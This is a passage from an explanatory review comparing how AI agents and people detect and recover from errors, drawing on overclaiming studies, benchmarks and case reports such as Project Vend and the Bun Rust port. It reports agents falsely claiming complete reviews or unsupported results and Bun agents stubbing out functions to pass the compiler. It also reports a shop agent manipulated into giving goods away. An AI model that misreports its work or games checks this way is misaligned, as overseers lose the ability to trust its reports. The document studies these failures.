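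Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked which files an agent had opened instead of relying on such judgements. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent how it had scoped the review. Every model's context could hold all the files, so length alone couldn't excuse an incomplete review.

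A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted the gap in 152. The first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A language model classified the claims, but it had a list of the unopened files to check them against.

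The tasks also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Unread files, rather than the false claim itself, explain most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that some defects might remain.

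When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents, the agents covered more files. But between 83% and 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. This may be because the agent writing the final report had less direct knowledge of what the others had read.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used only five tasks, which they designed to demand thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

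Training may explain why agents write such reports. If graders see only a convincing summary, they may reward an agent that claims to have read everything over one that admits it didn't. Alternatively, the agent may always have finished its work during training, so it never had to learn the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. Smyth and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reduced those claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure. Even so, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

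Models of the same period falsely claimed success less often in the robot tasks than in other studies. According to *CodeActionBench*, Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus did so in 34.2% and 26.8% with its two sets of software. The samples are small, and Astra's figure represents three of 20 failures. Agents that reached the limit never reported whether they had succeeded, so the rates may be lower partly because some runs ended before the agent could make a false claim.

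False reports are also common in ordinary programming work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from a random sample of real coding sessions against the records of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). A single inaccurate statement in a long report was enough to count, so 37% is not the rate at which the work itself failed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined users' accounts of failures, and 10.3% of those accounts described an agent misrepresenting what it had done.

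In one session from the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent had the means to find an error but did not look for it until its fix had failed. A user reported that a program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code was discarding every command for creating a table, because each block of commands began with a comment.

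The agent had made the edit, but it claimed a result that it hadn't established. It identified the cause once the user objected, so it didn't lack the knowledge. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Those averages leave out the false reports that nobody questioned.

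## People and models compared on the same tasks

The coding agent that had failed to create the database tables found its error after the user reported that the fix hadn't worked. To learn whether people recover better than models in that position, researchers have to give both the same tasks and feedback.

### Searching the web after a wrong answer

*TEC* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on web searches. Its Trial-and-Error Collection records 46 people, mostly university students, looking for the answers to 58 factual questions. Participants learned after each attempt whether their answer was right. If it was wrong, they reviewed a replay of their browsing, recorded what had gone wrong and what they would change, and tried again. They could give up after five failures.

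Four AI systems attempted the same questions, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with Qwen3-8B. One answered from memory, and another ran a search and answered from the results. The third was an agent that chose its own searches and which pages to read, and the fourth was an agent that operated a web browser. The models were also told when an answer was wrong. Before each new attempt, they received the record of the last one and had to reflect on it. The results for people and AI systems cover at most five attempts. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini, which did better than Qwen3-8B in all four systems.

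| | Right at first attempt | Right within five attempts | Recovered after a failed first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.6% | 88.9% | 74.5% |
| Agent with search | 58.6% | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| Search, then answer | 50.0% | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| Agent with browser | 36.8% | 59.6% | 37.1% |
| Memory only | 34.5% | 55.2% | 31.6% |

The best agent did as well as people on the first attempt but then fell behind, gaining 20.7 percentage points over later attempts compared with 32.3 for people. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues write that the models showed no significant gains over later attempts, which is too strong given this agent's improvement.

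The difference may come from how people and models searched. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues measured how close each query was to the original question in wording and meaning. After a failure, people's queries moved away from the question in meaning, so they were looking for something different. The models mostly reworded the same query. The agent with a browser often guessed web addresses from memory instead of searching.

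One of the questions was "Who sang Smoke Gets in Your Eyes first?" The answer is Tamara Drasin, who sang it on Broadway in 1933, but a search also turns up singers who recorded it, such as Gertrude Niesen. One participant answered Niesen, decided that they had misread the question, searched further and got it right on the second attempt. The agent with search needed four attempts. The agent with a browser gave Niesen as its answer for three attempts and got it right on the fifth. The model without search named one singer after another and never got it right.

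The system that searched once and then answered also failed all five times, but it came close, switching between Niesen and "Tamara" without ever giving the surname. A more lenient marker might have accepted that, so the failure is partly due to the form of the answer.

The gap in recovery rates is less certain than it appears in the table. The agent with search recovered on 12 of the 24 questions it first failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 69%. The human rate of 74.5% is just above that range. It is based on about a thousand failed first attempts, but these come from only 46 people and 58 questions.

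The two rates also cover different questions. About 42 people attempted each question, so a few probably got even the easy ones wrong at first, and they could usually correct the mistake on the next attempt. Those recoveries raise the human rate. The agent's rate excludes any question it got right the first time. A fairer comparison would use people's recovery rate on the 24 questions that the agent failed.

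Zhang, Zhan and colleagues used only questions that WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system, had answered wrongly, because questions that models already answer correctly are of little use for studying recovery. The first-attempt scores therefore don't measure performance on web questions in general, where models would probably do better. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B are small models from 2024 and 2025, far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the 50% figure doesn't apply to current agents.

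The study also can't show whether people notice wrong answers more often than models do. Both were told about every wrong answer, so detection in the revision formula was 1 for both. The 74.5% rate applies to people who knew they were wrong and had just had to work out why. Someone searching alone gets no such notice and may well stop at a wrong answer such as Gertrude Niesen.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

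*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a benchmark of 135 small games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses keys or clicks on cells, watches what changes and works out how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. Players will often form a wrong idea of the rules and have to notice this from what happens on the screen.

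The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels the first time they saw it. The foundation revised or dropped games that failed this test. The 100% figure doesn't show that a typical person can solve a typical game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. People completed them in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another.

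Some of the other players probably gave up. Participants received $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, so they could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. Across all the games the foundation tested, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 for successful ones, although players had at least 20 minutes.

The score for a model depends on how many actions it needs. If *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and *a* is the number the model used, the score for that level is:

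level score = (h/a)²

A model that needs 20 actions on a level where people need 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. Credit for using fewer actions than people is capped. Levels that the model doesn't complete score zero, and later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both results come from the private games that ARC Prize uses for its official scores. Astra was tested with ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that connects a model to the game and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write.

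With a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. In a run with this harness, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

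Much of a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model kept its reasoning and condensed its context.

The score also mixes error recovery with everything else that uses actions. If people need 20 actions for a level, a model that takes a wrong turn, notices and finishes in 30 actions scores 44%. A model that makes no errors but uses ten extra actions to try out the controls gets the same score. A model that guesses the rules correctly at once scores 100% without having to recover from an error. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), and the actions used before the restart still count.

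*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game affect the score. A model can therefore form a bad plan while reasoning, find the flaw and drop the plan without lowering its score. This may be the most useful kind of error detection, but it doesn't show up in the score, which would be the same if the model had started with a good plan.

The games also differ from open-ended work in showing players when they have succeeded. As ARC Prize acknowledges, each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, though the player doesn't know them at first. When a player completes a level, the game moves to the next, so nobody can hand in a wrong result that looks right, whereas an analyst can report the wrong average Kp index and get no signal that it's wrong.

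### Correcting wrong beliefs about the rules

To study recovery in these games, researchers need to know what the players believed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and the models' written reasoning. Both models scored below 0.5% at the time. They sometimes dropped a correct idea about the rules and sometimes kept a wrong one, much like the control-room operators who could not give up their first diagnosis.

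Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared models with people more closely in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They had people think aloud while playing the 25 public games, then compared 144 completed games from 64 players with 119 completed by newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models used harnesses that other researchers had built to help with memory, planning or working out the rules. For each error, Liu and colleagues looked for later evidence that the player had corrected it.

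| Kind of error | Corrected by people | Corrected by models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about a rule | 11 of 15 (73%) | 451 of 593 (76%) |
| Plan that didn't reach its goal | 916 of 1,002 (91%) | 728 of 822 (89%) |
| Input that differed from the intended one | 134 of 136 (99%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

The first row contains mistakes and the last contains slips. In one slip, a player clicked just outside a button, saw that nothing happened and clicked again. In one mistake, a player believed that a shape's length could change only after it entered another shape. The player later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough, and took back the explanation. As mismatch theory predicts, people corrected a larger share of their slips than of their wrong beliefs.

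People and models corrected similar shares of their errors, whereas Zhang, Zhan and colleagues found a gap. The models here were much stronger than the ones in that study, and they had harnesses designed for this kind of task. The human figure for wrong beliefs is very imprecise, because correcting 11 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 48% to 89%.

A bigger problem is that the data include only players who finished their games. A player who never gives up a wrong belief about an essential rule usually can't finish, so the worst failures to correct errors are missing for both people and models. When ARC Prize tested the same games, more than half of the human attempts ended without a complete solution. The true correction rates are therefore probably lower, but these data don't show whether the drop would be larger for people or for models.

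Models also had far more recorded wrong beliefs than people, at about five per game compared with about one in every ten games. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models write down definite rules in their notes and code, where an annotator can check them, while people leave much of their thinking unspoken. People may also be less likely to commit to an explanation. They said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule, without offering an explanation, compared with 29 times for models. Of the actions people took to get information, 41% were attempts to see what would happen, with no particular idea to test. The figure for models was 11%, though many of their other actions combined several purposes.

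The language model GPT-5.6 Sol helped label the records, some of which it had produced. Liu and colleagues report accuracy checks for other labels, such as the purpose of an action, but not for the error and correction labels.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often a model recognised a rule correctly and later abandoned it. With the Standard harness, Astra abandoned 55 of the 221 main rules it had recognised (25%). With the harness that preserves its reasoning, it abandoned 4 of 132 (3%). The comparison is rough because fewer of Astra's beliefs were visible with the second harness. But it fits the large difference between Astra's scores, and suggests that a model that can't keep its earlier reasoning loses correct conclusions as well as wrong ones.

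### Success on longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how success changes with task length. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

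In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance decays. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

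success = 2^(−t/T)

With the success rate set to 0.8, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took it as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part ruins the whole, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

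Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits a constant failure rate much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. METR's curves are less steep than Ord's. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives their average slope, which implies a ratio of about 0.2, so Opus 4.5 was unusual by that standard too.

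Ord has since given up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

success = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For people, *k* was about 0.37. The table shows the formula's results for these values.

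| | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at one eighth of the 50% horizon | Success at eight times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 0.32 | 92% | 0.4% |
| Agents (k = 0.6) | 0.15 | 82% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 0.05 | 73% | 22% |

A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent is therefore more likely than the agent to fail a short task and to succeed at a very long one. Opus 4.5's two horizons alone imply a *k* of about 0.48, between the values for agents and people, but the analysis of all its results gave a *k* close to that of other agents. Ord calls this puzzling and suspects noise, since there is little data for any single model. METR's type of curve also fits the data slightly better than this formula, and their predictions differ widely for very short and very long tasks.

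Ord had already noticed in 2025 that people's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord wrote that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% success at 12 hours, but he halved the success rate each time the task length doubled. It should halve with every additional hour and a half, which gives 0.4%, so the slow decline differs from a constant failure rate even more than he calculated.

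He suggested that people may be better at correcting parts of a task that went wrong earlier, but he also gave another explanation. METR's curve for people combines many individuals, and a mixture of abilities produces the same slow decline. Suppose each person's failure rate stays constant during a task, but half the people have a 50% horizon of 27 minutes and the other half have one of 10 hours. Together they succeed 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half and 22% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Nobody in this example becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on, but almost everyone who succeeds at the longest tasks belongs to the abler half.

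The same problem affects the curves for agents, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's data show whether an agent completed each task, and researchers infer the failure rate within a task by comparing tasks of different lengths. If some long tasks suit a model, its failure rate will seem to fall with time even if its chance of failing stays constant during a run.

Even a correct curve would not distinguish making fewer errors from repairing more of them. An agent that makes an error in 2% of steps and repairs half of those errors has the same chance of success, at every length, as one that makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs none. Researchers would have to examine the errors in each run, for both people and agents, to tell the two cases apart.

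## Case reports from long projects

Case reports can follow one error for days or months and describe what happened before it was repaired, including the failed repairs, which a success rate can't show. They can't show how common an error is, because there are few of them and people mostly write up projects that turned out to be interesting. The writers often took part in the project, and some have a reputation or a product to protect.

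### The gap in Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked on the problem for seven years, mostly in secret, and announced a proof in Cambridge in June 1993.

One part of the proof required an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object. Wiles first tried to get this limit with a set of techniques called Iwasawa theory. In 1991 he switched to a newer method, based on work by Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach. He believed he had extended it to the cases he needed, but the extension was incomplete.

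Nicholas Katz, a colleague at Princeton and one of the referees, went through this part line by line in the summer of 1993 and sent Wiles questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but he couldn't settle one that Katz raised in August. Katz had heard Wiles present the same material in lectures earlier that year, and neither had noticed the gap. Having a second expert was therefore not enough, and Katz probably found the gap because as a referee he had to check every step.

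The error in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was found two months after he announced the proof, and fixing it took another 13 months. Wiles at first underestimated the problem. In December 1993 he told other mathematicians that the calculation was not yet complete but he expected to finish it soon. He then brought in Richard Taylor, a former student. They couldn't repair the method, and by the end of August 1994 an alternative they tried had also failed.

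Wiles recounts in the introduction to the published proof that he then took one last look at the failed method, partly to state exactly what was blocking it. While doing so, on 19 September, he saw how to supply what was missing from his abandoned approach using Iwasawa theory. He and Taylor completed the new argument within weeks. Katz had located the faulty step a year earlier, but Wiles needed to understand why it failed before he could replace it.

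Andrew Wiles's repair of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is famous because it succeeded. Yoichi Miyaoka had announced a proof of the same theorem in 1988, but other mathematicians found a gap within weeks, and nobody repaired it.

### Two research papers by AI agents

Wiles returned to an idea three years after dropping it, but AI agents in one test dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never returned to them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and separate credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

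The agents handled the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. People had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. The agents also caught some errors in their results. Five times, a subagent (an agent given work by the main one) invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, found the problem. When a replication seemed to reverse one paper's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

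Both reviewers still rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 1 and the other 2.

The lower score went to a paper on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model's accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it received. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops that relied on a feature specific to this kind of model. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mainly after tests on artificially altered data. The agent then argued in its paper that signals from inside the model offer no advantage.

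Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion a huge leap from a few unsuccessful signals. Nguyen had also found in earlier work that these signals don't help, so the individual results were probably right and the mistake was to generalise from them. The paper recommended another alarm instead, but Nguyen recognised it as either an existing method or part of one, and couldn't tell which because the main text and the appendix described it in incompatible ways. The alarm also worked much less well on real changes in data than on artificial ones, with its score falling from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

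In the other paper, the agent tested whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can control its personality traits. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that the agent had picked the five main traits by hand and that the results didn't extend to a larger set of ten. The agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, so the measure may have been circular. There was little training text, and Africa thought this was largely why an attempt to produce harmful behaviour had failed. In a fair comparison, the new method was also no better than an existing one, which left little reason to use it.

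The agents had received many of these objections before they finished. Each could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. The reviewer pointed out in one review that six failed statistics don't establish that no advantage exists, and in another that the traits were hand-picked. It never recommended acceptance. The reviewer detected problems fairly well, but the agents repaired them poorly, adding caveats and narrowing their claims while keeping the same basic approach.

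Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, although some coauthors see it as fixation on an early conclusion. The form of the feedback may also have mattered. The reviews listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. An objection such as "hand-picked" also doesn't supply a better set of traits. Polat and colleagues saw a similar problem with chemical claims, where models often failed to correct an error when the checker flagged it without giving the correct value.

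Lack of time doesn't explain the result. The agent studying traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. They also missed errors that a simple program could have caught. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, and in one run an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files.

The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent found a real dataset to test on, but it spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and again produced a paper without a new contribution.

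The reviewers knew that AI agents had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa complained in a side comment that one paper missed the point of the original. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. No person attempted either question under the same limits. Several of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The AI reviewers raised similar objections, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the verdicts, but they might have rejected a good paper too.

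### A shop run by a language model

A shop gets more tangible feedback than a research paper because it makes or loses money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. People did the physical work.

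Claudius could find suppliers but made many errors of judgement. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold many below cost, which caused the shop's steepest loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

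A person usually pointed out these errors, at least in the cases where Anthropic reports how they were noticed. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount because about 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Another customer noted that the shop charged $3 for a drink that staff could get free from the fridge next to the shop, but Claudius kept the price.

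Claudius appeared to correct its discounting mistake when it announced an end to discounts, but it later resumed them. The shop's full history didn't fit in the model's context, so Claudius relied on notes, and the decision may not have carried over. Customers also kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the model too willing to agree.

Claudius also recovered once without identifying its error. On 31 March it described a conversation with a supplier's employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Staff objected that a language model can't do that. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and recorded a meeting that never happened, in which security staff told Claudius that somebody had altered it as a joke. After that it behaved normally. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the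 episode or why it ended.

Anthropic's second-phase report on *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by an AI agent, Claudius, that rarely had a loss-making week by the end of the phase. Claudius had gained access to what it had paid for each item, which made it easy to notice a price below cost. It could also collect payment before placing an order. Before making a customer an offer, it had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

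The report can't separate the effect of these changes from that of better models, because Anthropic also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

A second agent acting as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop even more per sale. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to both agents using the same underlying model and so sharing many blind spots.

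People still caught the errors that required outside knowledge. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, but dropped the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

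People could also talk the agents out of correct decisions. Late in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* tried both versions of the shop in its newsroom, as Joanna Stern describes in an article reprinted by To Vima. One journalist told the first version that it was breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it set every price to zero, and the business soon owed more than $1,000. The second version refused price cuts until another journalist produced forged board meeting minutes, and then it too gave everything away. The machine had no sensors, so the agents depended on people to tell them what was happening.

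Later models do better in simulation. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs of a simulated vending business. The simulated suppliers could be dishonest, but it isn't clear how the model would have handled the journalists.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

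Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand, and memory-management errors caused many of Bun's crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner supervising up to about 64 agents at once. The agents used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

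The project had a clear standard of success from the start, since the new program had to behave like the old one. Sumner asked for a close, almost mechanical translation and spent about three hours working out the rules for it with Claude. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

After the agents had translated the files, the compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, reported about 16,000 errors. These errors couldn't be ignored, because nobody could run the program until they were fixed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says there were about 1,600 errors and that fixing them took about 12 hours, but Sumner gives the higher number more than once, so the lower one is probably a misprint.

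However, the agents found a way around it. When told to get the code to compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner noticed and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

Two AI reviewers checked each change. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found errors that the compiler couldn't detect. In one such case, the new code released memory while another part of the program was still using it, which would have caused the same memory to be released twice.

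Bun's existing tests then compared the program's behaviour with what users expect. They were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Not every failure meant the new code was wrong. One test checked that Bun would reject a very deeply nested file, and it failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the file.

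Sumner mostly looked for faults in the process instead of correcting code himself. About two minutes into the full translation, he found that agents sharing one copy of the project were undoing each other's work, and he banned the commands responsible. He read parts of the old and new code side by side. Before accepting the new version, he also confirmed that the tests were really running, which mattered because a skipped test can look much like a passed one.

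The Rust version of Bun passed every test on all six platforms but still contained at least 19 errors that the Zig version didn't. According to Sumner, all of these had been fixed within eight weeks. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs code placed inside a certain kind of check, while Rust leaves the whole check out of the version that users receive. One of these checks contained a step that Bun's development server needed, so the server worked in the developers' test build but failed for some users.

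Another error was a lapse. An agent used a temporary value and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but the temporary value stayed. It lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

The count of 19 covers only known errors. Sumner's team has since run automated tests that feed unusual input to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, which have led to about 15 more fixes. In a blog post that July, the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 of the new Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent (Willison, 2026). This is some independent evidence that the program works in practice.

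### How feedback differed between the cases

| Case | Main external feedback | When it came | What recovery required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles's proof | A referee's questions | Two months after the announcement | 13 months, and a return to an abandoned approach |
| Research agents | AI reviews, then the original authors' verdicts | Reviews during the six days, verdicts afterwards | A new approach, which the agents never found |
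| Shop | Customers' objections and the shop's losses | Often only when somebody objected | Lasting changes to tools and procedures, made by people |
| Bun | Compiler, tests, AI reviewers and the engineer | Mostly within the 11 days, and up to eight weeks later for known regressions | Mostly small, local corrections |

The Bun agents had the most precise feedback. A compiler error gives a file and a line, and a failed test points to a behaviour, so detecting an error also partly identifies it. Katz's question also showed precisely where the argument broke down, but it gave no hint of how to replace the step. The shop's losses showed that something was wrong, but not which decision had caused them.

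Feedback can't explain all of the difference in outcomes. Sumner used a much newer model than the shop did, and the port cost about $165,000 at list prices, compared with $3,000 for each research agent. Translating a working program is also a different kind of problem from finding something new.

The research agents offer a better comparison, because the same model worked on both kinds of error in the same run and with the same budget. It repaired crashed machines, where running a command showed whether the machine worked, but it didn't repair the design of its studies, where it received only criticism and no test could confirm that a new design was better. Redesigning a study may just be harder than fixing a machine, though, and two papers aren't enough to tell whether the difficulty of the repair or the quality of the feedback explains the difference.

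## Studies of people checking the work of AI systems

The customers of Anthropic's shop, the engineer who moved Bun to Rust and the reviewers of the agents' research papers all caught errors that AI agents had left in their work. They had advantages that many checkers lack. The reviewers, for example, had already worked on the same research questions, while people who check an AI system's work often have no answer of their own to compare it with.

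Trained people sometimes miss errors that a simple search would reveal. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal filing that cited nonexistent court cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed the error, and the court relied on the cases in an order that an appeals court later vacated. Reviewers at leading conferences have also accepted papers with invented references. These examples don't show how often checkers fail, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing.

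### Monitoring and the loss of skill

The problem of overseeing automated systems is older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined factories and flight decks where computers had taken over most of the control, but human operators still had to monitor them and step in if they failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Experiments since 1950 have found that even highly motivated people lose attention within about half an hour when they watch a display on which little happens. Operators also monitor a system less well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

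Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand may be a beginner again after years of monitoring. Operators who control a plant manually may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing, but someone who has to step in during an emergency can't do that. The first people to monitor automated plants had learned the work by doing it, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

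Even an attentive and skilled operator has trouble judging a computer that makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge thought such an operator could only decide whether the computer's decisions seemed acceptable, and a plausible error would seem acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a controller pumps harder to make up for a leak, the level in the tank stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

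*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier studies, and not all of it applies to people who check AI work today. Someone reading a report or a code change has more to do than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit on attention may not hold for them. The loss of skill and the difficulty of judging a more capable system are more likely to apply.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers can test for it by planting errors in an AI system's output and asking people to check it.

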